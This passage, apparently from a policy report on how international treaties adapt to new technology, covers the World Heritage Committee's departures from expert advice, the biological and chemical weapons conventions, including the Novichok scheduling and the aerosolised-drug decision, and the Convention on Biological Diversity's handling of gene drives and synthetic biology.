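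The advisory bodies can recommend that the Committee list a site, refer it back for minor changes to the nomination, defer it for a substantial rewrite, or reject it. In *Measuring Divergence*, Patry and Jiang (2025) measured how far the Committee departs from this advice. They gave the four outcomes the values 1 to 4, counted how many steps the Committee moved each site towards listing, and divided the total by what it would have been if the Committee had listed every site. They then subtracted the result from one, so a score of 100% means that the Committee followed all the advice, and 0% that it listed every site regardless.

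The 2010 session in Brasília, which some scholars call a turning point, shows how the measure works. The advisers did not recommend listing sixteen of the nominations in the sample. The Committee listed nine of them anyway, softened the verdict on four and followed the advice on three. It moved the sites 17.5 steps out of a possible 29.5, and the remaining 12 steps give a score of about 41%. The score fell from around 60% in the mid-2000s to around 25% in recent sessions.

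The measure leaves out nominations that the advisers endorsed, which the Committee almost always lists, so the Committee follows more than 25% of the advisers' recommendations overall. The trend is still hard to dismiss, and a separate count by WWF, the conservation organisation, supports it. WWF found that 46% of the Committee's decisions on natural and mixed nominations since 2014 went against the advisers.

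Patry, who worked for eleven years in the convention's secretariat, and Jiang attribute the decline to politics. Career diplomats have replaced heritage specialists in many delegations, and governments trade support for one another's sites. Sessions seldom drew more than 100 people before 1992, but the 2024 session drew nearly 2,900. The guidelines do not justify any of this, since they still require decisions to rest on "objective and scientific considerations". The drift is therefore in how the Committee applies the guidelines, which comparing editions would not show.

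The Committee's defenders argue that advisers can be wrong, and that experts trained in one tradition may undervalue places outside it. In 2025 ICOMOS recommended rejecting Faya, a desert landscape in the United Arab Emirates with remains of early humans. *10 bits of trivia about the WHS of 2025*, a post on the enthusiasts' website World Heritage Site, reports that the Committee listed Faya by consensus and that Qatar told ICOMOS, in effect, that the organization did not understand the region. It adds that the Committee had listed a site after a recommendation to reject it only five times before, and that governments had informally agreed to withdraw such nominations in advance.

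If bias were the main problem, though, the Committee could ask for a second evaluation or change the criteria. Listing a weak nomination leaves its weaknesses in place, and some of these sites have no clear boundaries or lack legal protection. In IUCN's data, sites listed against its advice appear to have worse prospects than others. This suggests that the advisers were often right, though it doesn't prove that early listing harmed the sites, which were weaker candidates to begin with. The desk review introduced in 2021 may help a little, because although a government can ignore an unfavourable result, its eventual nomination must include the reviewers' report.

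### Wind farms, solar panels and impact assessment

The guidelines have mostly dealt with new technology through rules that name no technology. One paragraph invites governments to tell the Committee about major restorations or new construction that may affect a site's value, before they make decisions that would be hard to reverse. Another requires an impact assessment before any development project in or around a site. These rules apply to wind farms and motorways alike, so the Committee did not have to amend the guidelines when turbines grew tall enough to dominate a skyline many kilometres away.

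Separate manuals give more detail than the Operational Guidelines. ICOMOS published guidance on assessing impacts on cultural sites in 2011, and IUCN did the same for natural sites in 2013. UNESCO and the three advisers replaced both with a joint toolkit in 2022, according to Historic England's *UNESCO Guidance and Toolkit for Impact Assessments in a World Heritage Context* (2022). Heritage Tribune's *New project announced for Renewable Energy Transition and World Heritage* reports that by then renewable energy was causing a growing number of conservation disputes, and the secretariat had begun work on specific guidance with governments in Europe and North America. UNESCO had published that guidance, *World Heritage and Renewable Energy*, by September 2025, fourteen years after the first general manual, but no binding rule has followed.

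The guidance tells site managers to start with an inventory of the features that give the site its value. Small projects can go ahead under local planning rules if those rules already specify which installations are acceptable and where. Otherwise, the manager screens each proposal for possible harm. If harm looks possible, the developer must change the project or carry out an assessment, and the manager notifies the Committee through the national government. Screening catches cases that national law misses, such as rooftop solar panels, which often need no planning permission even though a few hundred of them can change the look of a historic town. If a lawful project still threatens a site, the guidance advises pausing similar developments until the government has fixed its rules.

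The manual also goes further than the guidelines, in which the Committee "invites" governments to give notice of projects. The manual says that they "must ensure" it. No government voted on this change in the Committee. A ministry under pressure to build wind farms may well treat the manual as advice, and it would be legally correct to do so.

So far, artificial intelligence has been peripheral to the Committee's work. WHITRAP, a heritage training institute in China, reported that a workshop at the 2025 session discussed Bulgaria's draft guidelines on AI in heritage. Bulgaria's culture minister wants human experts to keep the final decision. The Busan Declaration of July 2026 calls for responsible use of digital technologies in managing heritage (Park, 2026, *UNESCO adopts Busan Declaration for global heritage preservation*). UNESCO has gone much further on AI under its separate convention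 on cultural expressions.

### The danger list and the three deletions

When a government lets a site deteriorate, the Committee can put it on the List of World Heritage in Danger. The convention defines this as a list of sites that need major work and for which assistance has been requested. The guidelines broadened this by letting any Committee member or the secretariat make the request, and by counting a message of concern as assistance. The Committee can therefore use the list to publicly warn a government that never asked for help. Listing takes a two-thirds vote. The Committee then draws up a programme of repairs, with the government's agreement if possible, and reviews the site every year.

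The most severe sanction is deletion from the World Heritage List. The convention has no procedure for this, but the guidelines do. Deletion also needs a two-thirds vote, and the Committee must consult the government first. The Committee has used the procedure three times.

- **Oman, 2007.** The government cut the Arabian Oryx Sanctuary by 90% after finding oil there. The guidelines require a government to resubmit a site for approval before changing its boundaries so drastically, and Oman had not done so. The herd had fallen from about 450 animals in 1996 to 65.
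- **Germany, 2009.** Dresden built a four-lane bridge across the Elbe valley, which the Committee had listed in 2004 and declared in danger in 2006.
- **United Kingdom, 2021.** Liverpool approved large developments on its historic docks, including a football stadium. The site had been on the danger list since 2012, and the Committee removed it by 13 votes to 5.

Three deletions among well over a thousand sites are little evidence of whether the threat of deletion works, because a successful threat makes deletion unnecessary. Kakadu National Park in northern Australia is the usual example of success. In the late 1990s a company began building a uranium mine at Jabiluka, on Mirarr land surrounded by the park. The Mirarr people opposed it, thousands of people joined a blockade, and in 1998 a mission sent by the Committee recommended that the mine not proceed. Disko and Dorough identify this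 as a rare early case in which the advisers and secretariat raised human rights.

Australia lobbied hard against a danger listing. At a special session in July 1999, the Committee decided against one after the government promised that Jabiluka would not reach full production until a nearby mine wound down. Jabiluka never reached full production, and in 2005 the company agreed not to mine there without Mirarr consent. The Committee's pressure almost certainly helped secure the 1999 promise, which fell well short of cancelling the mine. Low uranium prices and the Mirarr's refusal to let ore cross their land probably did more to stop the mine.

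The timing is clearer in Venice. Three days before the Committee's July 2021 session, Italy banned cruise ships from the canals around St Mark's Square. The anthropologist Brumann notes that the world's press saw the ban as an attempt to keep the city off the danger list. The Committee did not add Venice to the list.

The same threat failed in Dresden. Residents had voted for the bridge in a 2005 referendum, and the courts held the city to the result. The danger listing put pressure on a federal government that could not easily overrule the vote or the courts, and the bridge opened in 2013. Italy's ministers, by contrast, could ban the ships by decree. This suggests the threat works best where the government that cares about the title also controls the project and loses fairly little by giving way.

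A threat also works only if the Committee is willing to carry it out. ArtDependence's *UNESCO World Heritage* (2026) reports that six sites joined the danger list at Busan, so the Committee still uses the list. But WWF found that members regularly soften IUCN's recommendations on both danger listings and nominations. At the session that removed Liverpool, the secretariat and IUCN recommended a danger listing for the Great Barrier Reef, citing damage from warming seas and poor water quality. Australia, then a Committee member, campaigned against the listing for weeks, and the Committee postponed the decision.

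## 1980 to 2026: Biological and chemical weapons conventions and new science

The World Heritage Committee can revise its guidelines every couple of years because a poor paragraph about wind farms, for example, is easy to fix at the next session. But a weapons ban has to cover a new weapon before its makers disclose it. The drafters of the biological and chemical weapons conventions therefore banned materials by their intended use, so that new ones would be covered immediately. The chemical convention also lists specific substances, and governments have to keep those lists current.

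| | Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Parties | 189 | 193 |
| How the ban works | By purpose | By purpose, plus three lists of chemicals that trigger inspection |
| Main meetings | Review conference about every five years | Annual conference, a 41-member Executive Council, and five-yearly reviews |
| Voting | Consensus | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds |
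| Permanent staff | Four | About 500 |
| Checks | Voluntary annual reports | Compulsory declarations and inspections |

The four BWC staff work in a UN office in Geneva. Several of the figures for that treaty come from their background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The chemical treaty has its own agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

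### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the BWC forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping biological agents and toxins unless a peaceful purpose justifies the types and quantities. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from CBW Events, which is run by Richard Guthrie, an analyst who has written daily reports on BWC meetings since 2006, explains that the rule covers far more than things that look like weapons, including pathogens nobody has discovered yet. The same culture of bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a military one. This means other governments have to judge what a laboratory is for, which is much harder than checking whether a substance is on a list.

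At review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties go through the treaty article by article and record what they agree it means in "additional understandings". At the first conference, in 1980, a few years after biologists had learned to move genes between organisms, the parties concluded that Article I was broad enough to cover recent science. At the second, in 1986, they stated that the convention applies to all biological agents and toxins, natural or artificial, whatever the method of production. At the fourth, in 1996, they added references to molecular biology and to applications of genome studies.

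The 1996 conference also declared that the BWC effectively prohibits the use of biological weapons. Article I does not mention use because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned it, though many governments had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The secretariat's 2025 paper includes use among the prohibited acts.

The parties adopt these understandings by consensus, so they carry more legal weight than the whaling resolutions that Japan had refused to support. The International Law Commission cited them in 2018 as an example of how a conference can interpret a treaty. But the consensus rule also lets one government block a new understanding. The 2001 conference broke up without a declaration, and the 2022 conference agreed a programme of work but no article-by-article review, so the 2016 text is still the latest agreed interpretation. This has done little harm to the ban, because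 Article I covers new organisms even without a new understanding.

### Lists on top of a purpose test

The CWC starts from the same idea. Chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention. Again, the types and quantities must fit the purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and law enforcement.

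The negotiators added three lists, called schedules, because inspectors cannot visit every factory that handles something poisonous. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 holds those that industry makes in bulk. States must declare facilities that handle listed chemicals, accept inspections and restrict trade, and the rules are strictest for Schedule 1. According to the annex that contains them, the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so an unlisted poison is still illegal as a weapon, though it gets less scrutiny beforehand.

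Formally amending the CWC is close to impossible. A single vote against a proposal at the amendment conference defeats it, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. The negotiators created a simplified procedure for changing the schedules, but only for technical or administrative changes. Some proposed AI treaties include a procedure copied from this one.

1. A party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it and must assess its consequences within 60 days.
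2. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
3. The parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the Council's recommendation stands.
4. If a single party objects, the next annual conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of it.

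Under the tacit acceptance procedure in shipping treaties, a government can exempt itself from an amendment by objecting to it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection only sends the proposed change to the Conference of the States Parties, and the objector is bound by whatever the conference decides.

### From Salisbury to the schedules, 2018 to 2020

Member states added no chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in its first two decades. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, which denied it. Laboratories identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that were not on the schedules. Using it was plainly illegal, but governments had not been required to declare facilities that made it.

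The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Russia made a rival proposal that covered more families of chemicals, and both proposals included the Salisbury agent. According to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a conference report for a network of non-governmental groups, the Executive Council adopted the first proposal on 14 January 2019, 90 days after its submission. The Council rejected Russia's proposal in February because many delegations doubted that its fifth family of chemicals met the criteria for listing.

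On 9 April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second. Both proposals therefore went to the same annual conference, which made a package deal possible. Russia revised the fifth family of chemicals in its proposal, the British and American governments reacted favourably, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The Director-General reminded governments that they did not need to ratify the changes (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). He gave formal notice on 10 December, and the new schedule, published in OPCW (2019), took effect on 7 June 2020.

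The change therefore applied to every party 27 months after the poisoning and less than 20 months after the first proposal. Without the objections, it could have taken effect about eight months earlier. This was fast for a binding change to a security treaty, but the two governments most at odds over Salisbury each had a reason to agree. Russia got its own text adopted, and Britain got a listing for the agent used on its territory.

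The list was soon out of date again. In August 2020, ten weeks after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not itself on the schedules. It was still an illegal weapon under the purpose test. A list of known substances will probably always miss some new ones, and the Navalny case is a good argument for keeping a general ban alongside the list.

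### Nineteen years to a vote on aerosolised drugs

A purpose test can be unclear about which purposes it permits. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which negotiators mainly associated with tear gas. In October 2002, armed Chechen separatists held about 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces released an anaesthetic into the building before storming it, and the drug killed more than 120 hostages. The convention allowed its use only if such a drug could be a legitimate police weapon.

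Doctors and scientists kept raising the question of whether police could use drugs to incapacitate people, while governments mostly avoided it. *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* (Crowley and Dando, 2024), by two University of Bradford researchers who had campaigned on the issue for years, describes how the question reached the OPCW. In 2007 the British Medical Association concluded that no drug could incapacitate people in a tactical situation without a risk of killing them, and that none was likely to appear soon. In 2012 the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, warned that several states seemed interested in such weapons. Legal experts, arms control groups and humanitarian organisations argued that police use would give cover to military programmes and gradually make poison acceptable again.

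Australia, Switzerland and the United States then led the diplomatic effort. From 2018 on, they narrowed the question to drugs released as an aerosol, which helped. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, had reported that such drugs do not count as riot control agents. Doses that are safe in a hospital can be deadly when spread through a room, because people inhale different amounts and react differently. The Executive Council recommended a decision in March 2021, and the annual conference adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10. The decision had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021).

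The OPCW's two-page decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), states that aerosolised use is "understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The conference presented this as a reading of the existing treaty, tied it to the current state of science, and asked the advisory board to report on new developments at least before each review conference.

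China, Iran, Russia and Syria rejected the decision as *ultra vires* (beyond the conference's powers) and therefore without legal effect. Russia had argued in 2018 that the convention did not regulate such use. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, also complained that the text did not specify which chemicals it covered, and told the state news agency TASS that about 10,000 substances with legitimate uses might be covered.

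The opponents have a legal case. The International Court of Justice refused to treat whaling resolutions as an agreement between all the parties when some had voted against them, and the same reasoning would apply here. Supporters can reply that the CWC expressly lets the conference decide questions about the treaty by a two-thirds vote, so a government that joined accepted that it might be outvoted. They can also argue that they only applied the rule on types and quantities that everyone had ratified. A court might well agree with the supporters on the substance and still give the vote itself limited weight.

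Crowley and Dando welcomed the decision as a significant advance, but they share some of Shulgin's concern about its vagueness and want a definition and an indicative list of drugs. They also note that it omits chemicals that act on other parts of the body and other ways of delivering them. The campaign settled for a narrow rule in order to get one at all, and even that took 19 years from the Moscow siege, compared with 27 months for the changes to the schedules. Part of the reason for the delay is that no state had an incentive to trade concessions after the siege, since the decision would constrain Russia and give it nothing in return.

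### Inspectors on one side, voluntary forms on the other

OPCW inspectors had made more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries by 2014, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stocks. Undeclared stocks are much harder to deal with. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but none did so in its first 25 years.

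Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but inspectors soon found the declaration incomplete. By late 2019, OPCW staff had held 22 rounds of consultations with the government about the gaps. The parties, which normally worked by consensus, began to vote. In June 2018 they decided that the OPCW should identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In 2023, AP reported, 69 countries backed a call to stop selling Syria materials and equipment for making poison gas. Bashar al-Assad's government still did not make a full declaration. After it fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated, and in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had hidden, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's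 *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The BWC has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation. In a more serious case, the Soviet Union, a founding party, ran a large secret weapons programme that went undetected for years. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

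In 1995 governments began negotiating a binding protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories. The US government rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. At the review conference that December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting collapsed. The American objection was partly sound, because a biological weapons programme needs no large stockpile and uses much the same equipment as a vaccine plant. Supporters of the protocol answered that even imperfect visits make cheating riskier and more expensive. Nobody has been able to test either view, because governments have not negotiated a replacement. The group's mandate still formally exists, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats that the newer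 talks are "without prejudice" to it.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange forms every year, known as confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The review conferences of 1991 and 2011 revised the measures. The parties "are to implement" them, but the treaty does not require them, and a government that sends nothing faces no consequence.

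CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 confidence-building reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The 2024 total was a record at the time, but it still covered only about 60% of the parties, nearly four decades after the system began. By 12 September 2025, 108 parties had reported for that year. Participation has been rising since 2017, and an electronic portal has made filing easier. Japan encourages first-time filers to send only the forms for which they already have the information.

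Even if every state took part, governments could not use the forms to check one another's compliance, because the forms are widely agreed to contain too little detail. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also questions the reports' accuracy and notes that there is no one to analyse them and that access to many is restricted. States might submit fewer reports if asked for more detail, but asking for less might make the reports useless. The forms are probably most useful domestically, because they make ministries find out which laboratories they are responsible for.

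### Who tells the diplomats about new science

The CWC requires the OPCW's Director-General to set up the Scientific Advisory Board, whose members serve as individuals. The board has no vote, but the sponsors of the 2021 decision used its findings on aerosolised drugs as their main evidence. When a subject needs more attention, the board creates a temporary working group with outside experts.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) met experts from IBM, Google DeepMind and other organisations in April 2024 to discuss artificial intelligence (AI), and co-hosted a conference on it with Morocco that October. Its AI working group of 15 experts started in January 2025, according to AiXist (2025), a non-governmental consortium on risks from AI. The EU and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted a meeting.

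The group's March report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design harmful chemicals, including some that are not on the schedules. The purpose test already covers those, so the ban needs no change. The experts were more concerned about detection, because some of the signs that inspectors look for may disappear if automated laboratories need fewer skilled people and customers can run them remotely. That would be drift by inaction in the inspection system, even though the ban's wording would still be adequate.

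The group recommended developing indicators of misuse to share with governments, and using AI to process declarations under human supervision. It also concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient" and called for continued monitoring. That call is sensible, though the group's own mandate was temporary. Its recommendations are advisory, and the OPCW and its member states are responsible for putting them into effect.

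The BWC has no equivalent board. National academies have tried to show that one could work. In February 2024 IAP, a global network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as a trial advisory body, with AI as the test topic. These experts too wanted continuous review.

Governments have been negotiating an official version since 2023 as part of a larger package, in a working group that the 2022 review conference created. The group's mandate also covers verification, confidence-building and access to peaceful technology. The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The science mechanism would have a Review Group, a Reporting Committee and temporary working groups. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates agreed in August 2026 that the mechanism would report to governments every year, with a five-year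 compilation for each review conference.

Delegates had earlier argued about how much control governments should keep over the experts. Some wanted the experts to report by consensus, while others preferred reports that set out disagreements. Some wanted only a review conference to have the power to create a temporary working group, which could mean waiting up to five years to study a new technology. Delegates also disagreed over what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest.

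The group also spent time on small wording disputes. China wanted it to "endorse" the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines for scientists and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence. The choice of verb matters to diplomats because the guidelines are soft law, and the wording determines how much support a government can later claim for them.

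By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. No government has to stand by any paragraph unless the whole package passes by consensus. The same rule has governed the talks on autonomous weapons. Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections in recent sessions, though the United States opposed several points in August, including funding from donors that are not parties to the treaty. The hardest dispute is about export controls, which some importing countries regard as a barrier to the peaceful science promised in the treaty.

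Some delegations have only one person, who cannot follow several small groups at once. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that non-governmental organisations can help by explaining the science and developing tools for reporting. However, their access is not guaranteed. At the OPCW's 2019 conference, some governments blocked certain groups from attending, and Ireland protested on behalf of 43 states.

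The working group will have five days to finish when its last session opens on 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie of CBW Events thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, because its parties could take up science advice and investigations of alleged use, and it has no clause on peaceful cooperation to balance against them. The group's chair wants the 2027 review conference to put the measures into effect immediately. If that conference only starts another round of talks, governments may have to wait until the next one, due in 2032.

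## 2000 to 2026: Genetically modified organisms, gene drives and synthetic biology

Diplomats who want a science review body for the Biological Weapons Convention can look to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), whose parties set up a regular review of new biotechnology in 2022 and dropped most of it two years later. Governments concluded the CBD in 1992 to conserve nature, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. It has 196 parties, but the United States has never joined. Tsioumani and Rabitz (2025) argue in *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* that the CBD was the main international forum on biotechnology in the 1990s and has since lost much of that role.

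The main safety agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000 and which entered into force in September 2003. The protocol covers any "living modified organism", meaning a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. The first shipment of such an organism for planting or release requires the importing government's consent, and the government must base its decision on a risk assessment. Grain for food or animal feed goes through a lighter procedure. More than 170 states have joined, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, all among the largest growers of genetically modified crops, have not.

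The convention's conference also took firm positions without a new treaty. In May 2000 it recommended that governments not approve field tests or sales of seeds engineered to produce sterile plants. Such seeds would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year. No company has sold them, although Monsanto, the best-known seed company, had already promised in 1999 not to.

### Techniques the drafters did not anticipate

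An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive is a genetic modification that passes to a larger share, and GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) gives a figure of more than 90%. Most current designs carry instructions for CRISPR, a molecular cutting tool. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into it. If 1% of the mosquitoes in a region carried a perfect drive that did them no harm, and the population mated at random, about 92% would carry it after eight generations, which is less than a year for malaria mosquitoes. An ordinary gene would still be at about 1%. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive rodents, but nobody is known to have released one into the wild.

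Synthetic biology covers many ways of designing or rebuilding living things, from cells assembled out of chemicals to proteins designed on a computer. The conference's 2016 working definition is broad enough to include almost any recent technique. Ten years later an expert group still found it unclear which applications count, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026).

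Gene drive organisms fit the protocol's definition fairly easily. Genome-edited plants are harder to classify, because a breeder can alter a few letters of a plant's own DNA without inserting anything foreign. Some governments say that nature or conventional breeding could have produced the same plant, so its combination of genetic material is not novel. Others reply that the protocol was written to cover plants made with modern biotechnology, as these are. If the first group is right, the protocol requires neither consent nor a risk assessment for the seed.

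The protocol's Compliance Committee advised the parties in 2024 to consider the effects of these differing interpretations. EU members and the large crop exporters disagreed sharply, and the parties only encouraged one another to submit information about their national rules. Because they did not settle the question, the same edited seed can still be a regulated organism in one country and an ordinary seed in another, although the treaty text has not changed since 2000.

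### The risk guidance, from "welcomed" to "noted"

An annex to the protocol gives a general method for assessing risk. In 2008 the parties set up an expert group and an open online forum to write more detailed guidance, and in 2010 they "welcomed" the first version, according to a later paper for the Convention on Biological Diversity. In 2012 they commended progress on the guidance but added that it was not prescriptive and imposed no obligations (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)*). Governments then tested the guidance, and in 2014 the parties asked for an improved version by their next meeting.

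The group delivered the guidance, but at Cancún in December 2016 the parties only took "note" of it and observed that other guidance and national approaches could also help, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2016). After eight years of drafting and testing, this was a weaker endorsement than the first version had received. The parties also closed the expert group, thanking it for completing its mandate, and ruled that nobody should present new guidance without their prior approval.

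Before the approval rule, experts could draft guidance on a subject and let governments react to it. Under the rule, governments had to agree that a technology needed guidance before experts could propose any, so a government that wanted no rules for a technology could block them before there was a text to discuss.

### Precaution on gene drives

The convention's conference first took up synthetic biology in 2012, when it noted that the field could have both good and bad effects. In 2014 it created a separate expert group and urged governments to take a precautionary approach, meaning that they should not wait for proof of harm before acting. By 2016 scientists had shown that CRISPR gene drives worked in laboratory insects. More than 160 campaign groups asked for a moratorium, but the conference did not agree to one.

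The campaigners also questioned who was advising the parties. In December 2017 ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that monitors new technologies, and its allies published emails showing that a public relations firm, using money from the Gates Foundation, had recruited scientists to contribute to the convention's online forum on synthetic biology. ETC Group considered this covert lobbying. Recruiting people to an open forum broke no rule, and campaigners coordinate too, but other participants could not see who was organising the contributions. In November 2018 the conference adopted a procedure for managing conflicts of interest in its expert groups.

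At the same meeting, the conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to apply precaution to gene drives. It said they should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a scientifically sound assessment of that case and with measures in place to limit harm. "Where appropriate", they should also seek or obtain the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, in line with national law. ETC Group presented the decision as a brake on the technology, while gene drive researchers were relieved that it was not a ban. Both were right, because the decision sets real conditions but allows a government to judge that consent is not appropriate, as the World Heritage guidelines do.

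### Horizon scanning for a single term

Horizon scanning is a regular search for technologies still in development, so that governments can prepare before anyone uses them. The 2018 conference agreed that synthetic biology needed it and asked a renewed expert group to recommend a procedure. In 2022, in Montreal, the conference set up a procedure for a single period between meetings, with a new group drawn from several disciplines. By 2024 the group had chosen five priority topics, including gene drives that alter wild populations on a large scale, vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, and the combination of synthetic biology with artificial intelligence.

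At Cali, Colombia, in 2024, the conference only "noted" this work and mentioned none of the five topics. It ordered an action plan to build developing countries' capacity in synthetic biology, and another expert group to identify the field's benefits and its positive and negative impacts. In *COP16*, a report for the campaign organisation Third World Network, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) called the decision "disappointingly hollow". They added that some assessment would continue through the new group, despite efforts to abolish the process.

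The process was vulnerable because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions and therefore act by consensus. A procedure created for one term needs a new consensus to continue, so governments that opposed this one could end it by withholding their agreement. Synthetic biology might have had a permanent place on the agenda if the parties had declared it a "new and emerging issue", but after years of argument they agreed in 2022 not to decide whether it was one. Some delegations doubted that the convention should deal with the subject at all.

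### What the gene drive guidance involves

Work on risk guidance under the protocol resumed more slowly. In 2018 the parties created a procedure for choosing topics. In 2022 they approved the drafting of voluntary guidance on gene drives, focused on mosquitoes, but not of guidance on genetically modified fish. They welcomed the finished text at Cali, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024). The guidance supplements the protocol's own risk assessment method, which is set out in an annex and has five main steps. An assessor would apply them to a gene drive mosquito roughly as follows.

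1. Identify every new trait that could cause harm. The drive itself is one, as well as any gene that it carries.
2. Estimate how likely each harm is, given where the mosquitoes would live and how far they would spread.
3. Evaluate how serious each harm would be, for example if a more dangerous mosquito species took over the empty habitat.
4. Combine likelihood and seriousness into an overall estimate of risk.
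5. Recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable, and what measures would manage it.

The assessor compares the modified mosquito with the unmodified one in the same environment. Where knowledge is missing, the assessor can ask for more data or recommend monitoring, but should not treat the gap as evidence of safety. These steps were designed with crops in mind, and regulators usually let a crop move from greenhouse to small plots to farms, learning at each stage. A gene drive built to spread may not allow a small trial, so its assessors have to rely much more on caged populations and computer models.

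The parties also called on governments to consider related issues, such as the traditional knowledge of Indigenous peoples, when deciding on releases. They invited users of the guidance to report how well it worked, and set up another expert group to rank further topics that governments proposed.

Voluntary guidance of this kind has some indirect legal force. Article 15 of the protocol requires parties to take "recognized" risk assessment techniques into account, and Tsioumani and Rabitz think the guidance qualifies. A government may depart from the guidance but would find it harder to justify ignoring it. Tsioumani and Rabitz's main complaint is that it deals mostly with mosquitoes, on which the World Health Organization already had guidance, and leaves out the rodents that other researchers want to modify.

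### Two lobbies on the way to Yerevan

Gene drive researchers and their allies want regulators to judge each organism separately. They think risk depends on the species, the modification and the place, and that regulators would learn little about these from a general review of "synthetic biology". Delay also leads to deaths, since malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing conservation methods are expensive and hard to scale up, and that countries need the capacity to develop new ones more than they need further assessments or horizon scanning. Crop-exporting countries also prefer case-by-case assessment, partly because rules for a whole technique can become trade barriers. Supporters of this approach were also encouraged when members of the conservation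 union IUCN rejected a moratorium on engineering wild species, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports.

Third World Network and ETC Group reply that a case-by-case assessment starts too late, after a developer has put in years of work and picked a site. A gene drive can cross borders, and nobody knows how to recall one. In *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), Third World Network accepts an action plan but wants it to concentrate on assessing and regulating the technology, especially in developing countries. Critics also ask who controls the technology. A 2024 study by Rabitz found that elite organisations based in the United States dominate gene drive research, whereas the people who would live with the mosquitoes are mostly in Africa.

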